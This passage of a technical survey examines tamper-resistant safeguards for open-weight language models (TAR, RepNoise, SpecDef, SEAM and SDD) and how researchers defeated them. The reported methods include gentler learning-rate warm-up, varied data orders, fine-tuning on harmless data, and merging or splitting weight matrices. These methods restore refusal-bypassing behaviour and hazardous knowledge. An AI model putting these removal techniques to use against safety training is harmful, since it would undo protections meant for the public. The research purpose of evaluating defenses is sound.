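Another version of TAR protects refusals instead of restricting knowledge. After five attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Before the attacks, the prompts succeeded more often against the TAR model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

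### From 5,000 steps to 500

The first version of the paper claimed much more. It reported an average post-attack biosecurity accuracy of 31.3% across 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. The final version limits the attacks to 500 steps because the resistance turned out to depend on the order of the attacker's training examples.

A software bug had hidden this. The code was supposed to shuffle the examples differently in each run, but a library function replaced the chosen random seed with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks. After fixing the bug, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one attack five times with different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, but after that the runs varied.

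The variation had come to light that December, when *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated TAR. The team included Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image defenses of 2018. They used only the kinds of attack that TAR's designers had said it could resist.

A replication reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model using the official code, with five random seeds per attack and 1,000 steps per run. All three attacks used AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002. According to the original report, two of them had failed completely and one had reached about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. The safeguarded model scored near 25% before the attacks, and the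 untreated model scored about 71%.

All five runs of an attack began with identical weights and used the same training text, so only the order of the examples determined which runs succeeded. Qi and colleagues argue that a defense should be judged by its worst run, because an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. The same run should also be used to judge whether the knowledge can return, because every run starts from the same model.

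They criticize the original averages on similar grounds. Of the 28 attacks in the first version, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology text with different settings, and only two used LoRA, so the average gave little weight to the attacks that worked best.

### An explosion in the first steps

To find out why the attacks failed, Qi and colleagues then plotted the attacker's loss and the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size, at each step. In the attacks that TAR often resisted, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply at the same time. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything.

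They tested this by raising the learning rate more slowly. One of the original attacks warmed up over 30 steps and then held the learning rate constant. The new version warmed up over 100 steps and then gradually lowered the rate. Ten steps into training, the old schedule had reached a third of the full rate and the new one a tenth. The early spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack now consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy. Both versions used the same amount of compute, about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

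This makes instability a convincing explanation for much of TAR's resistance, although Qi and colleagues state it cautiously and the new schedule changed two things at once. The mechanism probably differs a little from their account. AdamW rescales gradients, so a huge gradient does not by itself produce an equally huge step. But without warm-up, AdamW's first step moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, which can be too far where the loss is steep.

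TAR's obstruction also differs from the one in the two-weight example, where warm-up does not help. Warm-up was enough to get past TAR, so the steepness was probably concentrated near the starting weights. After some small steps, the model reached a region where ordinary training worked.

All the simulated attacks began at the full learning rate, which may explain why TAR was weakest against attacks that raised it gradually. Its designers could add warm-ups to the simulations, as they did with the mixed attacks. But a 100-step warm-up is longer than the whole 64-step simulated attack, and longer simulations would require more compute.

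The switch to entropy was meant to prevent this kind of result. The reversed loss had failed in development because it disrupted only the attacker's first steps. Entropy disrupted all 64 simulated steps, but the protection apparently still depended on the first few. When a different learning-rate schedule made those steps go smoothly, much of the resistance was lost.

### Signs that the knowledge remained

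Since training on biology text can itself teach the answers, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the safeguarded model on only the retain set, which covers knowledge TAR is meant to preserve. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions again largely recovered. They argue that truly unlearned information should not return when a model trains on data that do not contain it.

The retain set, however, consisted of biology-related text that a language model had labeled as not being about cellular biology, so some of it could have helped with the questions. But with some settings and seeds, training on the biology forget set or the retain set also restored the model's accuracy on the chemical and cybersecurity questions. Biology text can hardly teach a model how to attack computer networks, so at least some of the model's cybersecurity knowledge must have survived the safeguard.

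TAR's first released model still had the knowledge, and changing the test format was enough to reveal it without any training. In the standard question format, the model chose the correct answer 24% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding a marker for the beginning of the text, which the standard format left out, raised this to 39.8%. When Qi and colleagues put each question in Llama's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o extract the answer from the model's full reply, accuracy exceeded 45%.

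TAR's designers had meanwhile found that their retain data contained a significant amount of the biology material that the model was supposed to forget. They removed it and trained a second model, which stayed near 25% in every format. Qi and colleagues used this second model for the attacks above. Although it resisted rephrased questions, fine-tuning it on the retain set could still bring back much of the knowledge.

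The second model's improvement also came with more damage elsewhere. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of unrelated words and code fragments. Its answers to 100 such harmless biology questions had a perplexity of 16.4, measured with the older language model GPT-2, compared with 5.0 for the first TAR model and 3.8 for the untreated one. Higher perplexity indicates less fluent text.

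### Damage to other abilities

The original evaluation measured the general ability of the knowledge-restricted models with MMLU, which only requires picking a letter. Qi and colleagues found far greater losses on tests that require the model to write out an answer.

| Test | Untreated | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
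| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |

On GSM8K, the second model often began a plausible sentence and then drifted into nonsense. Both TAR models also complied more often with harmful requests outside the restricted field. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the untreated model gave a harmful answer to 22.2% of requests, the first TAR model to 58.3% and the second to 32.2%. Training the models to forget biology apparently weakened their earlier training to refuse.

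Damage this broad may explain some of the slow relearning but not all of it, because the same model regained most of its biosecurity accuracy in the successful attacks, once the training was stable.

### RepNoise

Qi and colleagues found similar problems in RepNoise, a safeguard from 2024 whose name is short for "representation noising". RepNoise is meant to stop a model from learning to answer harmful questions. It does not simulate attacks. Its training loss has three parts:

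L(retain) − α · L(forget) + β · L(noise)

The first part keeps the model good at ordinary text. The second rewards it for predicting harmful answers badly, as in the reversed loss of self-destructing models. The third measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, so minimizing it makes the activations look random. The constants α and β weight the second and third parts. The RepNoise paper describes the method as "removing information about harmful representations" and reports that the treated model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

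RepNoise's original test code did not shuffle the training data, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times on the released model, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At the two higher of the three original learning rates, the most successful runs made the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The original code also calculated the loss on the prompt and padding (filler that makes examples equal in length), as well as on the answers. When Qi and colleagues used a standard training program that counted only the answers, the attacks worked more consistently and RepNoise gave no visible protection.

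They then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples. One set gave the model the persona of an obedient assistant, and another came from an ordinary instruction dataset, chosen for its tendency to weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on either set largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions and took less than half the computing power of the attack with 10,000 harmful examples. Neither set contained harmful instructions, so the model must have kept most of the ability that RepNoise was supposed to remove.

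RepNoise and TAR therefore failed in related ways. Both pushed activations on unwanted text toward randomness and looked durable in a narrow range of training runs, but training on harmless data could reverse much of the effect. Gradient explosion has been shown to explain part of the apparent resistance only for TAR. Qi and colleagues did not trace RepNoise's apparent resistance to it, and part of that resistance came from the weaker training code.

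### What a higher cost is worth

A safeguard that attackers can break may still be useful if breaking it takes a lot of effort. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has to hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools, and the rating is useful even though the expert would eventually get in. Qi and colleagues ask designers to state the limits of their safeguards in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance increases the initial effort an attack requires, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other protections.

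The argument is sound in general but gives little support to TAR. Breaking TAR required a better learning-rate schedule, not more computing power. An attacker might spend some time finding that schedule, but once someone publishes it, everyone else can copy it, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Meanwhile, every legitimate user has to put up with a model that has lost most of its ability in mathematics and programming.

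A safeguard could also protect people from removing it by accident. Qi and colleagues say that resistance to harmless fine-tuning would count as progress, and TAR passed one such test. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics text, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% but its biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they used a tenth of the learning rate used in most of the attacks, and the experiments with the retain set show that harmless data can undo the safeguard under other settings. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that users must keep forget-set material out of their fine-tuning data, or the model may perform poorly.

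All of these results come from 2024 and from models with seven or eight billion weights, but TAR has not done much better since. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over attack settings and found that, under the worst attack, TAR's released model scored 0.12 lower for harmfulness than the unprotected model on a scale from 0 to 1. However, its score on a harder version of MMLU had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two. The benchmark measures refusals rather than hazardous knowledge, so it does not repeat TAR's main test, but its results give no reason to expect TAR's resistance to hold up on that test.

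## Spectral deformation: a weight edit that changes no answers and blocks training

TAR damaged the model while making it harder to retrain, so some of the slow relearning may have come from lost ability. Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) edits the weight matrices of real language models the way the earlier example edited weight A. Ordinary fine-tuning then breaks the model within a few steps, and lost ability can't be the cause because the edited model gives the same answers as before, including any hazardous ones.

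*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues) first presented the edit as a lock on all further training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (Rosati and colleagues) gives the full theory and proves that an attacker can undo the edit.

### How the edit works

Each layer of a neural network stores its weights in a matrix, which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Every matrix does this by rotating the vector, stretching or shrinking it by a fixed factor along each axis, and rotating the result. These factors are the matrix's singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 triples the length of vectors that point in one direction and keeps the length of vectors at right angles to it. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

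SpecDef has three steps:

1. Pick a few weight matrices. The main experiments used five, chosen at random from the types that respond best to the edit.
2. Multiply the largest singular values of each by a factor α. The main experiments changed the top 25.
3. Next to each edited matrix, insert a new one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

With α = 1,000, the matrix in the example would have singular values of 3,000 and 1, and the inserted matrix would shrink the first direction by a factor of 1,000. Together, the two matrices would give the same output as the original for any vector. The original matrix is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the singular values. The edit replaces Σ with a larger Σ̃ and inserts UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, so the product of the two matrices is still UΣVᵀ.

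The procedure needs no data or training. Editing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs 750 rounds of simulated attacks. Rounding errors can change the outputs slightly, but even at α = 1 billion, no benchmark score changed by more than one point. MMLU rose by 0.1 points, and accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions stayed the same.

### From a stretched matrix to a steep loss

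A chain of single weights shows where the curvature comes from. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁, then w₂, then w₃, all equal to 1. SpecDef with α = 1,000 raises w₂ to 1,000 and inserts a new weight c = 0.001 after it. For an input of 1, the output is still 1. But c multiplies a signal of 1,000, so a small change in c changes the output by 1,000 times as much. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along c is 1,000 squared, or 1,000,000. Plain gradient descent then diverges at any learning rate above 0.000002, although the curvature along w₁ and w₃ is still 1.

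Rosati and colleagues prove a similar result for whole matrices. Parts of a network's Hessian are products of the form ABC, in which B is a weight matrix and A and C depend on the activations and other weights. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any part, which gives

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

The cosines measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches align with the directions that the next matrix passes on. If the directions do not align at all, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Changing several singular values instead of one makes good alignment more likely.

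The proof that SpecDef raises curvature applies this bound to the wrong part of the Hessian. It uses the part that links the layers before and after the edit, where the inserted matrix cancels the stretching. The numerical check uses the part that includes the inserted matrix, where curvature does increase. In very small three-layer networks, raising σ₁ of the middle matrix from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's largest singular value from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

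The classical step count for a bowl-shaped loss, mentioned earlier, depends on L, an upper limit on the curvature anywhere on the loss. If θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the goal and ε the acceptable gap in the loss, the count is

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

A 10,000-fold increase in L therefore multiplies the count by about 100. For plain gradient descent on any smooth loss, the paper's corresponding count grows with L², so the same increase multiplies it by 100 million.

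Rosati and colleagues chose to increase L rather than the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, which they consider an unpromising target. Pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier methods that tried to push them further away did not work.

These formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so a larger L does not prove that training must take longer. The case for SpecDef rests instead on the learning rate. The highest rate that avoids oscillation is about 1/L, and many language models learn almost nothing at rates below 0.000001. If the edit pushes the highest safe rate below that level, any rate high enough to teach the model much will also break it.

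*Removing Information Content*, by Rosati and colleagues, describes edits of this kind as equivalent to training the original model with a badly chosen rule. If a matrix A rewrites the weights without changing the loss, plain gradient descent on the rewritten model takes the same path as gradient descent on the original with every gradient multiplied by A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ. In the two-weight example, dividing a stored weight by 100 is equivalent to multiplying its gradient in the original model by 10,000. Anyone who knows A can correct the training rule exactly.

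### Retraining an edited model

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B after an unlearning method called ELM had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues retrained it with AdamW three times at each of five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003, for up to 510 steps per run. A run ended early if the model answered 60% of held-out questions correctly or if its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled. They call the doubling divergence and count it as a success for the defense.

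Without SpecDef, the model reached 60% accuracy in 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and in about 30 at the others. With α = 1,000, at least one of the three runs diverged at the lowest rate, and all three diverged at each higher rate. With α = 2,500 or more, every run diverged at every rate, and final accuracy was between 17% and 31%, close to guessing. At α = 10,000, most runs had failed by the first check, at step ten.

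They repeated the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any unlearning. The model already answered about 51% of the questions correctly, and SpecDef does not change a model's answers. The results were almost the same: at α = 2,500 and above, every run diverged at every learning rate. The model would therefore score as highly resistant on a relearning test even though no knowledge had been removed from it.

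The α needed to block training depends on the task. When the ordinary Llama model was trained to answer harmful questions, some runs still succeeded at four of the five rates with α = 10,000, and only α = 1 million stopped them all. The scores at intermediate values are hard to interpret because the grading program sometimes marked gibberish as harmful. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, retrained with LoRA, α = 10,000 was enough at all three rates tested.

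Warm-up does not explain these failures. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training, or 51 steps, so a run that failed at step 10 had reached only about a fifth of its nominal rate. But each run ended as soon as perplexity doubled, so some of these models might have recovered with more training.

### Small multipliers and low learning rates

SpecDef can also speed up relearning. A small version of the edit, with α = 10 in 20 layers, quickly undid several unlearned models' resistance to relearning (see the earlier section on image classifiers). In the edited directions, each training step changes the model's output more, as it would at a higher learning rate, so the model learns faster as long as training doesn't diverge.

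Weak protection can therefore be worse than none. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues retrained a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that no longer produced nudity. After retraining, a detector found nudity about 311 times in images from the unprotected model and about 408 times in images from a model protected by SpecDef with α = 1,000 on a single matrix. Using the same α on all 48 matrices of the targeted kind reduced the count to zero.

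The same effect weakens the argument about a floor on learning rates. If the trainer wants the chain of weights to output 2 instead of 1, the first step at a learning rate of 0.000001 moves c from 0.001 to 0.002, the value needed for that output. An unedited chain would hardly move at that rate. The edit lowers the highest safe learning rate, but it also lowers the learning rate that some of the weights need. Training is slow only if the behavior also depends on weights outside the steep directions, as it did on weight B in the earlier example.

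An experiment with an image generator that had unlearned Van Gogh's style suggests that this happens in practice. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all 48 matrices, then retrained the generator on Van Gogh-style images at several learning rates. The table gives one of their measures of protection, the percentage by which the generator's images resembled the original style less than a retrained unprotected model's images did. A figure near zero means that the style came back about as well as it would have without SpecDef.

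| Learning rate | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.0001 | 44 | 44 | 77 |
| 0.00001 | 33 | 40 | 77 |
| 0.000001 | −8 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.0000001 | −9 | −2 | 39 |

At α = 10,000, lowering the learning rate to 0.000001 apparently removed the protection. At α = 100,000, removing it took a rate ten times lower. Only α = 1 million protected the model across the whole range of learning rates. Some of the protection at high values came from breaking the model, and at α = 1 billion every image came out black.

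The language-model tests did not use learning rates below 0.000001, because an unedited model failed to relearn within 510 steps at lower rates. That cutoff is sensible for an unedited model, but it excludes the rates most likely to work on an edited one. Relearning did diverge at every tested rate, but this does not rule out a lower rate that works.

### Why adaptive steps do not cure it

In the two-weight example, dividing each weight's step by that weight's curvature brought the step count back to 44. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers. Two of them, Sophia and AdaHessian, work roughly this way, estimating the curvature along each weight and taking smaller steps where it is high. The third was Muon. The table gives the average number of steps the ELM model took to reach 60% accuracy, at one learning rate per optimizer. "Diverged" means that all three runs diverged.

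| Optimizer | Learning rate | No edit | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 0.000005 | 36 | diverged | not tested | not tested |
| AdaHessian | 0.000003 | 60 | diverged | diverged | not tested |
| Muon | 0.00005 | 316 | 140 | diverged | diverged |

Muon lasted the longest, and at α = 1,000 the edit more than halved its step count. But at the two lower learning rates tested, Muon did not reach 60% within 765 steps even on the unedited model, so those runs provide little evidence about whether it can overcome SpecDef.

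Adaptive steps worked in the two-weight example because the steep direction lay exactly along weight A, so the optimizer could shrink A's step without affecting B's. But SpecDef stretches singular directions, each of which mixes many weights.

The example changes completely if we rotate it. Let the loss have a curvature of 10,000 in the direction where errors a and b grow together, and a curvature of 1 in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks. The Hessian is then

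| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5,000.5 | 4,999.5 |
| **b** | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 |

The diagonal entries, which give the curvature along each weight, are equal. An optimizer that uses only these entries divides both steps by 5,000.5, which has the same effect as lowering a shared learning rate. At the best stable rate, an error in the flat direction takes about 23,000 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value, as many as with plain gradient descent. The off-diagonal entries contain the information that would help, but Sophia and AdaHessian do not use them.

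Rosati and colleagues found this pattern in a network small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian. The network had to separate two intertwined spirals of points, and after SpecDef the sharpest curvature was mostly off the diagonal. They tuned each optimizer separately for the original and the edited network. AdaHessian's accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. KFAC, which uses some off-diagonal entries within each layer, fell from 84% to 62%, and Adam fell from 81% to 65%. Guessing would give about 50%.

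Newton's method uses the entire Hessian and would solve the rotated example in one step. But for a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Newton's method also relies on the curvature staying roughly constant over each step. In the chain of weights, the curvature along c is the square of w₂, so it changes at a rate of 2w₂ with respect to w₂. Raising w₂ from 1 to 1,000 raises that rate from 2 to 2,000, so the method becomes reliable only much closer to the solution.

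The theoretical guarantee here is weaker than the one for plain gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues call it "permissive" because larger singular values allow the curvature to change faster but do not force it to. The spiral experiment adds little evidence, since Newton's method scored only about 62% before the edit and about the same afterward.

Muon discards the singular values of its update and keeps only the directions, so every step is about the same size however steep the loss is. But the known guarantee for Muon still depends on L, and the trainer has to lower the learning rate as the curvature rises.

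Some curvature-aware optimizers did much better against earlier defenses. GradDiff, an unlearning method, trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. At the same learning rate, a GradDiff model took 223 steps on average to recover with AdamW and 73 with Sophia. The weight matrices of these earlier models, including TAR's, had ordinary singular values, so something other than the stretching SpecDef uses made them hard to retrain.

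### Undoing the edit

The simplest way to undo SpecDef is to multiply each edited matrix by the one inserted next to it. This restores the original matrix with one multiplication per pair and no training. Rosati and colleagues mention this weakness briefly and say they did not try to hide the edit because they had a more general attack.

An attacker should also be able to get around the edit by freezing the five edited matrices and their inserted partners, then training the rest of the model. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues point out that an edit confined to frozen weights leaves the gradients of all the other weights unchanged. A tester could use either method to check whether a behavior is still present.

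The general attack targets any defense that raises curvature, including one that hides its changes better. Rosati and colleagues first prove that such a defense has to act through the weight matrices. If the inputs have a limited size and the network's other parts, such as its activation functions, cannot stretch signals by much, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit.

The second theorem limits how many layers an attacker needs to add to reverse the increase. An attacker can split a matrix with a very large singular value into several matrices with smaller ones. Stretching by a factor of 1 million, for example, is the same as stretching twice by 1,000, three times by 100 or six times by 10. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, adding at most (k − 1) · n layers reduces it to the kth root of M. This number of layers grows linearly with k, while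 the defender has to increase α by a large factor to make the attacker add one more layer.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B with a single edited layer. One added layer was enough to make retraining work again at α = 100,000, two at 1 million and three at 1 billion. The stretch per matrix was at most about 316 when retraining worked and at least 1,000 when it failed.

Rosati and colleagues also edited every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. The inserted matrices alone increased its size to 876 million weights. To retrain the edited model, they had to make it about 4 times larger at α = 100,000, 6 times at 1 million and 10 times at 10 million. These increases are larger than the single-layer test would suggest, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. In one of these cases, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to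 7.5 seconds.

These figures come from one attack that works, so they are an upper bound on what an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues consider less demanding attacks unlikely, but merging the matrices requires far less against the published version of SpecDef, and it makes the model smaller. The general attack matters if a defender finds a way to spread the compensation through the network so that nobody can tell which matrices belong together.

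The theorems cover methods that slow training by raising curvature, and splitting a matrix reverses such an increase without changing what the model computes. They do not apply to methods that remove a behavior. If an unlearning method had erased the basis of a behavior, splitting the matrices would not restore it, and the attacker would have to teach the behavior from the beginning.

### Safety without attackers, security against them

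Rosati and colleagues judge SpecDef by two standards. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and the aim is to prevent accidents, such as a company weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless customer records. In the security regime, attackers with some skill and money want to remove the protection.

They conclude that SpecDef is practical in the first setting but cannot give guarantees in the second. They say that even a large increase in training cost would deter only attackers with few resources and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. They suggest that security may have to come from outside the weights, for instance from hardware that verifies what software is running or encryption that limits what a user can do with the model.

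The conclusion about security is well supported, since Rosati and colleagues' own attack works and a simpler one exists. The case for safety is less clear. An accidental fine-tuning run would fail and leave the company with its original copy of the model, still safe but no better at the company's task. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that controlling curvature could keep a model from learning to hack its reward. For now, this would work only by blocking all training, and they propose future work to limit the effect to particular kinds of data.

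In the workshop paper, Rosati and colleagues give another reason to use SpecDef even though experts can undo it by merging a few matrices. They compare it with digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, and with the laws against circumventing it. Copy protection is often easy to break, but breaking it can be illegal, and someone who does so can hardly claim it was an accident. If the law treated model weights the same way, SpecDef could be useful despite being easy for experts to undo.

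## Self-destructing models: making harmful training damage the model

SpecDef can break a model under almost any further training, so it also stops legitimate users from adapting the model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) attempts a more selective defense, called SEAM, that would break the model only when someone trains it on harmful data. The idea of a self-destructing model is older, but the training method in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) was designed only to make a harmful task hard to learn. SEAM is meant to make every step of progress on harmful data worsen the model's performance on everything else.

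### Opposed gradients

SEAM computes two gradients at the model's current weights. The harmful gradient, g_a, is the gradient of the loss on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and the benign gradient, g_b, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary questions paired with helpful answers. An attacker who takes one fine-tuning step on harmful data moves the weights a short way against g_a. At learning rate η, this changes the benign loss by about −η(g_a · g_b), so the benign loss rises when the dot product g_a · g_b is negative.

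SEAM measures the angle between the two gradients by their cosine similarity:

cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM adds the cosine to the training loss, so minimizing the loss pushes the gradients toward opposite directions.

Suppose a model with two weights has a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and a benign gradient of (−0.4, −0.3). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5 and their dot product is −2.4, so the cosine is −0.96. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker's step changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.4). To a first approximation, the harmful loss falls by 2.5 and the benign loss rises by 0.24. With a benign gradient of (0.4, −0.3), the cosine would be 0 and the same step would leave the benign loss unchanged.

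The trap has two limits. First, the cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, and a well-trained model sits near the bottom of its benign loss, where the benign gradient is short, so the first harmful steps may do little damage. Second, unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some directions lower both losses, though ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not search for them. In the example, changing the weights by (0.2, −0.2) lowers the harmful loss by about 0.2 and the benign loss by about 0.02.

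### The other two terms

The full loss is

−log(L(harmful)) + α · L(refusal) + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term is an unlearning term, which rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. It is meant to make the attack take more steps, so that more damage accumulates. The logarithm weakens this term's effect as the harmful loss L grows, because the gradient of log L is the gradient of L divided by L. TAR had earlier dealt with the same runaway growth by capping its reversed loss.

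The second term preserves the model's usefulness by training it only on refusals, written by GPT-4o, to the same harmful questions. Wang and colleagues found that this preserved general ability better than training on ordinary data did. Without this term, the model did little better than guessing. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.01.

### Approximating the second derivatives

To lower the cosine, the trainer has to know how both gradients turn as the weights move, which depends on second derivatives. Let ḡ_a and ḡ_b be the gradients scaled to length 1, c their cosine, and H_a and H_b the Hessians of the two losses. The gradient of the cosine is then

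H_a(ḡ_b − cḡ_a) / ‖g_a‖ + H_b(ḡ_a − cḡ_b) / ‖g_b‖

The Hessians are far too large to compute, but the formula only needs the product of each one with a single vector. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector. The trainer can estimate it by moving the weights slightly, computing the gradient again and comparing:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

For a single weight w with loss w⁴/4, the gradient is w³ and the second derivative at w = 1 is exactly 3. With ε = 0.001, the estimate is (1.001³ − 1) / 0.001, or about 3.003.

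The cosine term therefore takes four gradient calculations per step, two at the current weights and two at shifted ones, and it roughly triples SEAM's training time. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most about

(ε/2) · (K_a/‖g_a‖ + K_b/‖g_b‖)

where K_a and K_b limit how fast each Hessian changes nearby. A smaller ε lowers this bound but makes rounding errors worse. A value of 0.001 worked well in their tests. At 0.000001, and at 0.01 or more, either the defense became weaker or the model lost ability before any attack.

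### What harmful training did to SEAM models

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B with SEAM for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. This lowered its average score on four multiple-choice tests only from 51.6 to 50.8. They then attacked the model by training it with AdamW for 250 steps on 1,000 new harmful examples. The table gives averages over 20 runs at each learning rate. Harmfulness is a classifier's score, from 0 to 100, for the model's answers to harmful questions, and ability is the average score on the four tests.

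| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, the SEAM model lost some ability but kept refusing; the published samples at 0.00005 are fluent refusals. At 0.0001, it produced strings of short words and punctuation. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, but its ability score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8.

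Gentler training got around TAR but not SEAM. At a learning rate of 0.000001, harmfulness was only 9.9 after 12,500 steps, and the model had collapsed by 50,000 steps. The damage is therefore unlikely to come from steps that are too large for the curvature. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks that mixed ordinary data with the harmful data to protect the model's ability. Harmfulness stayed below 10, and ability stayed between 42 and 45. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. The protected model reached 94.4% accuracy on a sentiment task, compared with 94.0% for the unprotected model, and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 18.8%.

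The cosine term caused the collapse. When Wang and colleagues left it out, attacks hardly affected the model's ability. When they kept it but cut β to 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and an ability score of 47.3. The unlearning term evidently gave little protection against that attack, and the near-zero harmfulness in the table came from breaking the model.

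Results on newer models were less clear. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30. By that standard, one attack compromised Llama-3.1-8B (12.6 and 35.5) and another compromised Llama-3.2-3B (17.5 and 40.4), although the unprotected versions reached a harmfulness of about 78. SEAM also reduced the ability of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack.

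An outside test was much less favorable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports training a new SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuning it for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Afterward, 73.4% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. Wang and colleagues had run a similar test on Llama-2 with data that were one-fifth harmful, and measured harmfulness at 9.5 with SEAM and 76.6 without it. The two tests differ in the model, SEAM's training data, attack length and scoring, so it is hard to know which difference matters. But the results give good reason to doubt that SEAM's protection carries over reliably to new settings.

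### Self-degraded defense

Self-degraded defense (SDD) aims at the same outcome without calculating angles between gradients. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on about 8,000 harmful questions, each paired with a well-written answer to some other question. For instance, a request for help with bullying a child online gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They replace any answer that a similarity check flags as relevant. In another version, each answer begins with an explicit refusal.

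Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's existing answers to the same questions less likely. In an ordinary chat model, the existing answers are refusals, which the attacker wants to remove anyway. An SDD model instead responds to harmful questions with good answers on unrelated subjects, and Chen, Lu and colleagues expect that suppressing these will make the model worse at answering anything.

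This link is looser than SEAM's. A biography can become a less likely reply to a question about bullying while remaining just as likely a reply to a question about its subject. Even with a valid proof, the supporting theorem would establish only that general ability falls under some settings of a simplified model. The last step of the printed proof is wrong because it requires a sum of non-negative terms to be smaller than a part of that sum. The inequality the theorem depends on can still be true, but the proof does not show that training on irrelevant answers makes it true.

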